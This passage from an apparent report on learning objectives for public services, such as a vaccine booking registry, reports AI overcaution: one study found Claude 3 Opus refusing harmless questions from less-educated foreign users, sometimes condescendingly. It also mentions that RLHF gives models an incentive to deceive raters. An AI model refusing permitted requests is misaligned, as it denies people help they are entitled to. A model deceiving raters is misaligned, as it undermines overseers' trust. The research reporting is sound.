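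These users were simulated, and the main results concern completed tasks rather than access for disabled people. An equivalent test for a registry would compare the checker's score with how many screen reader users managed to book. That takes far longer than running axe-core, which is why it is tempting to use checker scores as a reward.

### Accessibility errors across the web

Every year, WebAIM runs its accessibility checker, WAVE, on the home pages of the top million websites. WAVE detected an average of 56.1 errors per page in 2026, up from 51 in 2025. Low-contrast text appeared on 83.9 percent of the pages, up from 79.1 percent.

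The average number of errors was 56.8 in 2024, so the rise roughly returns it to its level of two years earlier. The share of pages with at least one detected failure rose from 94.8 to 95.9 percent, a change that Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, thinks a statistician would probably consider normal variation. Ott's figures also show little long-term change. The share was 97.8 percent in 2019, and the same six kinds of fault have accounted for nearly all the errors since then.

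According to Wanscher and colleagues, WebAIM's 2026 report names AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor to the rise. The results from the 90 sites make this plausible, but nobody has shown it to be true, and a scan of finished pages cannot identify who or what wrote them. The timing also gives some reason for doubt, because developers were already using AI widely between the 2024 and 2025 scans, when errors fell by 10 percent.

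Pages have also been getting bigger. Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* gives an average of 1,437 elements per home page in 2026. That is about 14 percent more than the 1,257 WebAIM counted the year before. Errors rose by 10 percent, so the number of errors per 100 elements fell slightly, from about 4.1 to 3.9. Page growth alone could account for the increase in errors, but users still encounter more of them on each page.

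The two explanations are compatible, since AI makes it easy to add things to a page. To measure AI's effect, researchers would have to compare sites that agents built with what people would have built instead. Huq and colleagues mention earlier studies in which language models wrote slightly more accessible code than people did. If that holds for whole websites, AI could make the average page element more accessible and still leave users with more barriers, by helping people publish more and larger pages.

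### Accessibility in law

The law can turn an unstated need into a requirement, much as implied terms in an employment contract apply without being written down. If accessibility is a legal duty, an agent does not need to guess whether the official cares about blind users, because the official is not allowed to leave them out.

The European Accessibility Act took effect on 28 June 2025 (Agiledrop, *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 2026). It covers many consumer products and services, including online shops, banking, e-books and transport tickets, but exempts the smallest service companies. A health ministry's booking site would instead come under an older EU directive on public-sector websites and apps. In practice, complying with either law involves meeting WCAG, because organisations show compliance through a European technical standard that incorporates it.

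In the United States, the Department of Justice adopted a rule in 2024 that requires the websites and apps of state and local governments to meet the middle of WCAG 2.1's three levels. Larger governments originally had until April 2026. WebAIM's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026) reported rumours that the department might withdraw the rule. The department kept the rule but postponed that deadline by a year just before it arrived, according to QualityLogic's *Accessibility Industry Update* (2026).

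The EU's AI Act separately requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to make those systems comply with the EU's accessibility rules. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services such as health care. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until 2028. The accessibility duty would probably cover an AI system that decided who could have a vaccine, but it would not cover an ordinary booking site merely because an AI agent wrote the code. The public-sector directive would still apply to that site.

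In *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India*, decided on 30 April 2025, India's Supreme Court held that digital access is part of the constitutional right to life and liberty. The case concerned the online identity checks used by banks and telephone companies. Some checks require people to blink at a camera to prove that they are alive and present, which some survivors of acid attacks cannot do. Blind people had trouble lining up their faces or signing on a screen. The court ordered regulators to allow other ways of proving presence, and it required accessibility audits and the involvement of blind people in testing. The testing requirement goes further than a rule based on WCAG alone, because blind testers can notice problems that a checker misses.

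It is hard to tell how much these laws achieve. Errors rose in the first WebAIM scan after the European Accessibility Act took effect, but the scan covers the whole world and came only eight months later. Home pages of American government (.gov) sites averaged 19.6 errors in 2025, compared with 51 for all sites. For more than two decades, the law has required federal agencies to make their technology accessible, which may be part of the reason. Government pages also carry few advertisements, and WebAIM found more errors on pages that used almost any of the popular advertising systems.

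### Barriers on a page that passes

Even a page that meets every criterion can present barriers. Wanscher and colleagues cite a study by Power and others in which WCAG 2.0, an earlier version, covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered. A volunteer who adapts computers for disabled people wrote in a comment on WebAIM's website that the cookie notices on almost every new site are a serious barrier for some of the people he helps, because they need 10 to 15 seconds to move a pointer to a button. Yet in WebAIM's 2025 scan, sites with common cookie-notice software had fewer detected errors than average.

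WCAG also assumes that people know how to use the device. Suppose a man of 70 borrows his daughter's smartphone to book a vaccination. The site has strong contrast, clear labels and full keyboard support, but he does not know that the page continues below the edge of the screen or that three short lines stand for a menu. When the site texts him a code, he has to leave the page to read it, and he cannot find his way back. The World Wide Web Consortium's additional guidance on cognitive and learning disabilities comes closer to addressing his difficulty because it includes advice on clear layout, but it still concerns page design. An axe-core scan of the site would find no errors even if he never managed to book the vaccination.

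## Learning the objective from people instead of writing it

A booking count, a set of weights, an accessibility score and an instruction to an agent are all objectives that somebody wrote down. Some researchers propose that a system instead treat its objective as uncertain and learn about it from people. The evidence could be what users do, how they answer questions, how they rate the system's output, or even the objective its designers wrote.

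### The written objective as evidence

According to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), engineers write rewards by thinking of some situations and choosing a reward that works well in them. In the paper's example, Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into it.

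Their remedy is to treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants, gathered only in the situations she had in mind. They assume she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in those situations:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how good that behaviour is by Alice's true standards, and β is how skilled she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the one she wrote. On a map without lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour. Alice's choice is therefore no evidence of which she meant, and if the two were equally likely before she chose, they still are.

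The researchers tested this in a simulated grid world, where 5 percent of the test map was lava and the training map had none. The robot planned cautiously, choosing the route that did best under the worst plausible reward. It entered the lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector. The cautious robot did less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that labelled every patch of ground as dirt, grass or target, which made it harder to infer which rewards were plausible.

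The method works only if the possible rewards include something close to the true one. If every possible reward for a registry concerns app bookings, the system will never infer that people without the app matter. Caution can also rule out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and a cautious registry might likewise avoid a telephone line because it had never used one.

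### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the system acts while it is still unsure what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the person wants. She knows θ, but the robot has only probabilities for it, which it updates as it watches her. If the robot learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it aims for her to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

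When a person and a robot share the same reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot what she values. In one example, a woman values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is 0.52. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. On her own, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. The robot might take the two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50.

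The paper proves that people do not, in general, teach a robot best by acting as if it were not there. This is a problem for systems that learn from usage logs, because the people in those logs were trying to do things like book an appointment and did not know they were teaching the system.

Early assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Its assistant predicts the finished house and the person's next actions, then uses these predictions to plan ahead. If it builds a wall too high and the person removes one block, it removes the other excess blocks. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

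Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models this way but have not tried it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to agents that use language models. The method accounts for the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and receiving the wrong help, so the agent asks only when the answer is likely to justify the user's effort.

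These systems need a model of how people behave, and a poor one can mislead them. The model behind the Minecraft assistant drew on 18 recorded sessions with five people. If a registry's assistant learned from fluent app users, it might interpret a long pause as a sign that the user has lost interest, when he is trying to find the text message with his code.

A registry also serves many people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) notes that the impossibility theorems of voting theory apply when a system serves several people, and that those people may have an incentive to mislead it about what they want. The paper suggests that this incentive shrinks when people have to live with the choices they make while the system is learning.

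### Two plans for the registry

Such a system could face a choice between two plans for the 1,000-adult registry. The plan with the most bookings serves 766 people but only 22 percent of those who need help. The plan with a 50 percent floor serves 600 people, including half of those who need help. Suppose the system does not know whether people value total bookings or the coverage of the least-served group, and scores each measure out of 1,000.

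| Plan | Score if bookings matter | Score if coverage matters | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most bookings | 766 | 220 | 493 |
| 50 percent floor | 600 | 500 | 550 |

At even odds the system chooses the floor. If p is the probability that bookings are what matters, the first plan wins only when

766p + 220(1 − p) > 600p + 500(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 280/446, or about 63 percent.

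If the system asked and got a reliable answer, it would score 766 in one case and 500 in the other, an average of 633. That is 83 points more than it would average without asking, so it should ask unless doing so would take more than 83 points off its score.

A pilot might not help at all. Suppose the ministry first tries the registry in a town where everyone has a smartphone and nobody needs help to book. There is only one group, so the plan with the most bookings is also the plan with the best coverage of the least-served group. Designers who cared about either would have been equally happy to write "count bookings". Bayes' rule says

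new odds = old odds × P(evidence | bookings matter) / P(evidence | coverage matters)

The two probabilities are equal, so even odds stay even no matter how many people in the town book successfully.

A town with both groups would be more informative. Suppose the designers can write either "count bookings", which produces the first plan, or "raise the lowest coverage", which produces the second, and they choose each with probability proportional to exp(score/100). They would write "count bookings" 84 percent of the time if they cared about bookings and 6 percent of the time if they cared about coverage. If the system started at even odds and was given "count bookings", it would assign a probability of about 94 percent to the designers caring about bookings and choose the first plan.

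But this calculation assumes that the designers saw everyone the plan affected. If they looked only at the booking screen, they missed the adults who could not open the app, and the system's confidence will be unjustified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses a simple model of designers' mistakes, and they leave systematic errors to future work.

### How to compare the scales

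The choice also depends on how the two scales compare. Scoring both out of 1,000 makes one percentage point of coverage worth ten bookings. But 1 percent of the 300 people who need help is three people, so somebody could argue that a point should be worth three bookings. The plans would then score 66 and 150 if coverage matters, and their averages at even odds would be 416 and 375. The first plan would now win, although nobody's wishes have changed. Knowing which goal people hold does not determine this exchange rate, so somebody has to choose it or ask about it separately.

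In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a further difficulty with cautious planning. With the scores in the table, the worst case is 220 for the first plan and 500 for the floor, so a cautious system chooses the floor. Now suppose the first plan is already running and the ministry scores each plan relative to it. The first plan scores 0 whichever goal is right, while the floor scores −166 or +280. The floor now has the lower worst-case score, so the cautious system keeps the first plan. If the floor had been running, the system would have kept the floor. Moving the zero point like this never changes which plan has the higher average, but it can change which plan a cautious system chooses.

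### Learning from ratings

Developers of language models usually learn what people want by collecting ratings. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model typically assumes that

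P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers.

Suppose 100 people compare two answers to "How do I get vaccinated?" Ninety prefer a short answer that links to the app, and ten prefer one that also gives a telephone number. The reward model fits these preferences best by scoring the short answer higher by ln(90/10), or about 2.2. Unless the model can tell who is asking, training will push it towards the short answer for everyone.

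Laidlaw and colleagues also point out that raters can be fooled into approving an unhelpful answer, which gives the model an incentive to deceive them. They add that because raters usually judge a single reply, training discourages the model from asking a question before answering. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person wants, whether or not she approves of the answer.

### Whose ratings developers collect

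*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that alignment data tend to over-represent native English speakers from wealthy Western countries. Outsiders can seldom check this for a particular model because, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes, public rating datasets rarely include detailed information about the raters. The latter paper uses PRISM, a dataset that does include this information, to test whether developers could weight raters by sortition, the random selection method that citizens' assemblies use.

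The effect of the imbalance is uncertain. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently favoured the opinions of some social groups over others, although how closely a model matched any group depended mainly on the model. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters to choose between two actions in everyday situations, and the traits they favoured were similar across nationality, age and gender. Both results may well be right, since people can disagree about politics and still agree on how to treat a colleague. Neither study examined whether people with and without smartphones rate answers about booking differently, which is the relevant question for a registry.

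Whether raters need to be representative, and why, also depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three views. If raters only extend the designers' judgement, representation doesn't matter. If they supply evidence that designers lack, it matters because a blind rater, for example, may notice something that no sighted rater would. If they have independent authority, like a small legislature, leaving a group out is unfair even if its members would have given the same ratings.

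*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) balances its raters against the census, which corrects for characteristics that the census and the survey both record. This cannot fully correct for digital exclusion when the rating is online, because a 75-year-old who rates chatbots on a website is probably not typical of 75-year-olds. AI systems also supply a growing share of the ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that a bias could then pass from one model to another without a human rater, which would make its origin harder to trace.

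### Models that serve some users worse

A model may also give worse answers to some of its users. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short invented biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly for men with little education.

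| Model | No biography | American | Iranian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 73.7 |

Claude answered 92.9 percent of questions correctly for a highly educated Iranian man, so nationality alone explains little of its drop to 79.8 percent. It refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. The researchers judged about 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. Claude declined to tell one user from a village which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, although it answered the same question correctly for others.

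The results for the other two models are less clear. In a second test, where the biographies were nearly identical apart from education and country, GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama's score on the science questions fell for every biography, including that of a highly educated American (67.4 percent), so it may just have been bad at ignoring irrelevant text. The biographies were also caricatures. One user introduces himself by saying "book learning not my strong", and few people describe themselves like that before asking a science question.

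Later studies partly support the finding. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, and found that users' descriptions of themselves could change whether a model answered a factual question correctly. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 models prompts with 15 personas that varied in gender, race, religion and disability. Some personas led some models to refuse harmless requests more often, but the results also depended heavily on the model and task, and the researchers concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of personas.

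A model's response also depends on how a person reveals her identity. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 responses from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Refusals rose when users stated that they were Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English. The answers to dialect speakers were also less sanitised, particularly on politics and religion. The dialect appeared only in a single line that the researchers wrote, so real speakers might get different results.

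### Whether the gaps persist in 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the original test on the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is unclear whether Claude 3 Opus's refusals persist in models several generations newer. There is more recent evidence about how well people write, which language they use and what device they have.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested 34 models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. They translated real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency and scored the models' answers from 1 to 5. Requests were rated on a four-level scale for content, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation), and a one-level increase in any of these was associated with an answer scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. A request one level lower on all four would therefore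 score roughly 0.3 to 0.5 points lower, while using a model a tenth of the size lowers the score by about 0.2 points.

That gap is substantial, but some of it may be fair. "Content" includes how fully the request develops its ideas, and a vaguer request might reasonably get a vaguer answer. The requests were also machine translations, and the AI judge that scored the answers agreed only moderately with human raters.

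In medicine the gap was much smaller. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.5 reword medical exam questions in the style of different users, then gave them to GPT-5.4-mini. It answered 82.4 percent correctly when the questions were worded in the style of someone with low literacy, and 83.4 percent when they came with expert instructions on how to reason. This was the only one of ten comparisons to reach statistical significance, which could easily be chance. When another model rewrote every question before it was answered, the two scores rose to 83.4 and 83.9 percent. The rewording kept every clinical fact, whereas real patients might leave out a symptom.

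The largest gaps in these newer studies concern language and hardware. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests models on the foundations of early reading. Cloud models averaged 91 percent in English and 79 percent in Kiswahili, while models small enough to run on a phone or tablet averaged 47 and 24 percent. A Kiswahili speaker with a poor internet connection may therefore have to rely on a model that gets about three in four of these questions wrong, even if the best cloud models treat all their users alike.

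### Choices that do not show what people need

Even a system that learned equally well from everyone would have to interpret their choices. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) models people as having both impulsive and considered preferences. The length of time people stay on a platform does not show whether they value what they find there or just find it hard to stop, and designing for longer visits may leave them worse off.

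Habits cause similar trouble in a registry. Suppose older users nearly always take the first slot on the screen, even at a clinic an hour away. They may want the earliest appointment, or they may not have noticed that they can search by distance. The logs look the same either way. The ministry could find out by moving the distance filter to the top of the screen, or by asking people afterwards whether the slot suited them. Choices are still useful evidence, but a system needs a way to test why people made them.

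Asking people what they prefer also has problems. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot based on how the question is asked. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. It isn't clear that these raters should be removed, though. Some may be guessing, but others may be reading in a second language or struggling with the website, and removing them would make the data represent fewer people.

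People also lower their wants to match what they expect to get. The blind woman who lets her son book for her may sincerely prefer this, and an assistant that learned from her would keep sending the forms to him. In such cases, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum look at what people are able to do as well as how satisfied they are. Critics worry that this approach lets experts overrule her. A registry can largely avoid the conflict by making the site work with her screen reader and then letting her choose. If she still prefers her son's help, the ministry can learn much more from that preference than it could when she had no alternative.

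*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection, that preferences are the wrong target. They do not capture the reasons behind people's values, and some values may not fit on a common scale. The paper proposes aligning an AI system with norms suited to its role and negotiated by the people concerned. A good booking clerk, for example, helps everyone who is eligible rather than giving the slot to whoever wants it most.

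This suits a public service well and would protect people whose preferences nobody has recorded. But people still have to agree on the norms, and the adults who are missing from the ratings could easily be missing from that negotiation too. Norms also do not remove the need to learn preferences, because a clerk still needs to know which day suits the person at the desk.

### People who give no signal

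An adult who never reaches the registry makes no choices in it, rates none of its answers and corrects none of its mistakes. If the 700 adults who can book online use the app ten times each, the system will learn a lot about them. But those 7,000 visits could look the same whatever the other 300 want, so the visits may not change the odds any more than the pilot did.

A system that is uncertain about its objective can still protect the 300, as long as someone has allowed for their needs. At even odds, the system chose the 50 percent floor without any observations from people who needed help. It did so only because its designers had listed the least-served group's coverage as something people might value, and had figures showing that the first plan would reach just 22 percent of that group.

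## Checking whether the people a system is for are served

The easiest evidence to get about a running registry is its usage log, but the log covers only people who use the registry. Suppose 1,000 adults want a vaccine. Of these, 700 start a booking in the app and 686 finish, while the other 300 never open the app. The log shows that 98 percent of bookings succeed (686/700), but only 69 percent of the adults have an appointment (686/1,000). Validation has to count the 300 adults who are missing from the log.

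Coverage is the product of two rates:

share who start × share of those who finish = 0.70 × 0.98 = 0.686

Developers can calculate only the second rate from the log. If they fixed every fault that stops people from finishing, 14 more adults would get appointments. A staffed desk that served half of the other 300 adults would get appointments for 150 more.

### Finding the missing people

The figure of 1,000 has to come from outside the registry. A ministry usually has three places to look.

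| Source | What it adds | Whom it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Census | The number of adults in each district, by age and sex | People who have moved since the count or avoided it |
| Household survey | Who has had a dose, who tried to book and what stopped them | Homeless people and those who decline to answer |
| Clinic records | Doses given, including to people who walked in | Anyone who never reached a clinic |

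The census gives the denominator, but it counts all adults, including those who don't want a vaccine. Only the survey can distinguish people who declined from people who could not book, and interviewers have to conduct it door to door or at least by telephone.

Results by group also need a denominator. Njoku, Joseph and Felix (2021), in *Changing the Narrative*, report that among vaccinated Americans whose race or ethnicity was recorded, 60.3 percent were non-Hispanic White, 17.4 percent Hispanic and 10.4 percent Black. Those are shares of the people who got a dose. The proportion of Black adults who got one is the number of Black adults vaccinated divided by the total number of Black adults. The records were also incomplete, which Njoku and colleagues consider an obstacle to spotting disparities quickly.

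Incomplete records can still be informative if the ministry reports how many there are. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 adults are over 65. Of the 686 bookings, 60 are for people over 65, 566 are for younger people and 60 have no age. Coverage of the older group is between 30 percent (60/200) and 60 percent (120/200). If every booking without an age were for an older person, coverage would be 60 percent for the older group and 71 percent (566/800) for younger adults, so the older group is at least 11 points behind. Dropping the incomplete records would give a gap of 41 points, and reporting only the total would not show the gap.

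### Arkansas's work-reporting rule

In June 2018, Arkansas became the first US state to attach a work requirement to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Adults aged 30 to 49 had to spend 80 hours a month on work or another qualifying activity, such as job training, unless they were exempt for a reason such as disability or pregnancy. The state used existing data to excuse about two-thirds of enrollees from reporting. The rest had to report every month through an online portal, and anyone who missed three months in a year lost coverage, although a missing report did not show whether the person had worked.

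By December the state had removed nearly 17,000 people. In *Medicaid Work Requirements*, Sommers, Goldman and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,955 low-income adults by telephone, about half in 2016 and half in late 2018. They compared Arkansans aged 30 to 49 with other age groups in the state and with adults in Kentucky, Louisiana and Texas. Before the rule began, nearly 97 percent of the Arkansans in the target group already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

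The share of this group without insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. After adjusting for trends elsewhere, the researchers estimated that the rule raised it by 7.1 percentage points, with a wide margin of error (0.5 to 13.6 points). They found no significant change in employment, and the rule could do little to change it because nearly everyone already complied.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how many people the state removed wrongly. The survey represents about 140,000 Arkansans aged 30 to 49, of whom 3.9 percent, or about 5,500, did not meet the requirement in 2018. Even if the state had removed all of them, more than 11,000 of the people it removed would have complied or qualified for an exemption. The true number could be somewhat lower, because people may overstate how much they work when interviewed.

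A third of enrollees in the target group had heard nothing about the rule. Only about half of the people the state had told to report did so regularly. Of those who did not, 32 percent cited a lack of internet access, and 40 percent thought they did not meet the requirement, although all 22 people who gave this reason appeared to meet it, based on their answers. These percentages come from a few dozen people, so they are better evidence of which obstacles people faced than of how common each one was.

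Only 14 percent of the people contacted completed the survey, and people without a telephone could not take part. Sommers and colleagues also could not tie any one person's loss of coverage to the rule. But the state's own count of removals supports their estimate, and without the survey the state would have had no figure for how many of the people who failed to report were complying.

### The defenders' reply and the national rule

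Seema Verma, who ran the federal agency responsible for Medicaid, said in September 2018 that the agency would not draw "rash conclusions after only a few months of data", as quoted by the campaign group Community Catalyst in *Study Confirms Work Reporting Requirements in Arkansas Don’t Work*. Federal and state officials argued that any effect on employment would take longer to appear and that many people who lost Medicaid would later get private insurance.

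*Medicaid Work Requirements In Arkansas* (Sommers, Chen and colleagues, 2020) tested this with another 2,706 interviews in late 2019. Eighteen months after the rule began, employment had not increased, and the researchers found no significant change in employer insurance. Most of the lost coverage had come back, but only after a federal judge stopped the rule in spring 2019. Among people in the target age group who had lost coverage in the previous year, 56 percent had delayed care because of cost and 50 percent had serious problems with medical debt, though some of them would have lost coverage even without the rule.

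This answers the officials only in part. The rule was in force for about ten of the eighteen months, so nobody knows what effect it would have had if it had continued. But most of the people it targeted were already complying, and a longer trial could not have changed that.

A 2025 US law extends the idea, requiring many adults on Medicaid to work or volunteer for 80 hours a month or study at least half-time. The law applies only in states that expanded Medicaid to more adults, according to PBS News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (2026). At the end of November 2026, the federal government was giving states six extra months before they had to remove anyone, according to Newsday's *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026). Nebraska started early, and *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*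 (Galewitz, 2026) attributes the losses there to the same cause as in Arkansas. The Congressional Budget Office expects the policy to leave 5.3 million more people uninsured by 2034, as Fortune's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026) reports.

### An AI chatbot on the Social Security telephone line

The US Social Security Administration pays pensions and disability benefits, and many people reach it through a national telephone number. The telephone platform it has used since August 2024 includes an AI chatbot that answers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation of all kinds, including simple menus, handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the fiscal year to September 2025, up from about 300,000 a month the year before.

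At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the agency's inspector general audited the phone line's performance figures and published the results in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

| What the agency measured | Its figure | What the audit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer, September 2025 | 7 minutes | 19 minutes for callers who stayed on hold, and about 62 minutes for those who chose a callback |
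| Callers served in the year | 68 million | About 25 million other calls ended without service |
| Problems resolved at first contact | 87 percent of survey respondents | The survey excludes callers who dealt only with automation |

The speed of answer is so much shorter than either wait because the agency counts a caller who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Over the year, staff answered 9.3 million calls from people on hold and 23.8 million through callbacks, which took an average of 108.6 minutes to arrive. The agency's average for the year was 15 minutes, but counting the wait for callbacks would raise it to at least 78, even if nobody on hold had waited at all.

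There is a case for leaving the time people spend waiting for a callback out of a measure of hold times, because they can get on with their day. But the measure becomes misleading when officials describe it as the wait for service. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) notes that the Social Security Administration and its commissioner had used "wait time" and "average speed of answer" interchangeably.

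The inspector general concluded that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. The agency announced this as confirmation of its success (*Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security*, 2025), while Warren accused the commissioner of lying about waits. Both sides can cite the audit because it verified the agency's calculations but did not judge whether the agency's definitions capture what callers need.

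The main gap in evaluating the chatbot is that the survey at the end of a call excluded callers handled by automation, who were about half of those the agency counted as served. The agency collects feedback on automated service through its website instead, so someone who phones because she cannot use the internet is unlikely to report that the chatbot misunderstood her. The official figures show how many calls automation handled but not how many callers it helped, because the inspector general did not audit the platform itself.

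### Testing agents with simulated users

Developers could look for such problems before launch by having people try the agent, but they often have a language model play the customer instead because it is cheap and always available. τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, gives an AI agent customer-service tasks such as returning an order or changing a flight, then checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

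In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They recruited about 40 people for each group they compared, but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over. Each person attempted four of 18 shopping tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that simulated customers succeeded half the time on average. The table gives the success rates of the American participants.

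| Age | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.2 |

The simulation's average success rate was about right for speakers of Standard American English, but it overestimated success by 11 points for the other group and by nearly 17 points for that group's oldest members. Age alone did not lower success, since older speakers of Standard American English did slightly better than younger ones. A report that broke the results down only by age or only by dialect would have missed the worst result.

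The difference between dialects remained after the researchers allowed for education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. However, they recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, so other differences between the groups may explain some or all of it. The oldest group's result is based on fewer than 90 conversations. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant, and the researchers did not test older people outside the United States.

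A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), found that simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators worked through the same 165 tasks with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulators. Simulated customers volunteered more details at the start and seldom got annoyed. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1 percent of its messages were short, compared with 29 percent of people's.

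The automatic score was also a poor guide. When it marked a conversation as a failure, people judged the conversation successful 71 percent of the time. They also judged a third of the conversations it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some of the disagreement may come from the benchmark, since the score doesn't credit other valid ways of solving a problem.

Simulators are improving. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes varied personalities for them, such as terse or sceptical customers. Judges took these simulated users for human 80 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as those from ordinary simulators, and agents trained on them did better with real people. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, trained a very small model on about 88,000 real support chats from a telecoms company. Human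 judges could hardly tell its conversations from real ones, but a classifier did so with 98 percent accuracy. *SimulatorArena* (2025) draws the more optimistic conclusion that simulators with suitable user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people.

A public service still needs to know which people a simulator resembles. A model trained on support chats learns only from customers who managed to open the chat. The human studies have a similar limit because Zhou and colleagues recruited everyone through an online platform. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then checking a smaller set of tasks with people. A ministry could recruit some of those people in clinic waiting rooms, and it would learn most from the groups with the lowest coverage. Three blind testers were enough to find serious barriers on websites with high accessibility scores.

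### Routes that do not depend on the app

Testing will not find everything, so a service also needs safeguards that work when its specification is wrong. A walk-in desk or a telephone line can help people who can't use the app, even if nobody predicted why they can't. Someone may have no phone, or the app may have an unreported fault, and in either case a clerk can book the appointment.

The main requirement is staff, who may come from another service that people need. In July 2025, the Social Security Administration (SSA) began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to its national telephone line. The average speed of answer fell from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes that month, but employees did not serve visitors to their offices on the days they were assigned to the phones. Managers said they had seen no major problems at the offices, but the SSA Office of the Inspector General did not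 check this.

Offline alternatives can also come too late or offer less than the online service. Arkansas added telephone reporting in late December 2018, after it had removed nearly 17,000 people from Medicaid. In India, people could eventually walk in for a vaccine, but only an online booking reserved a dose.

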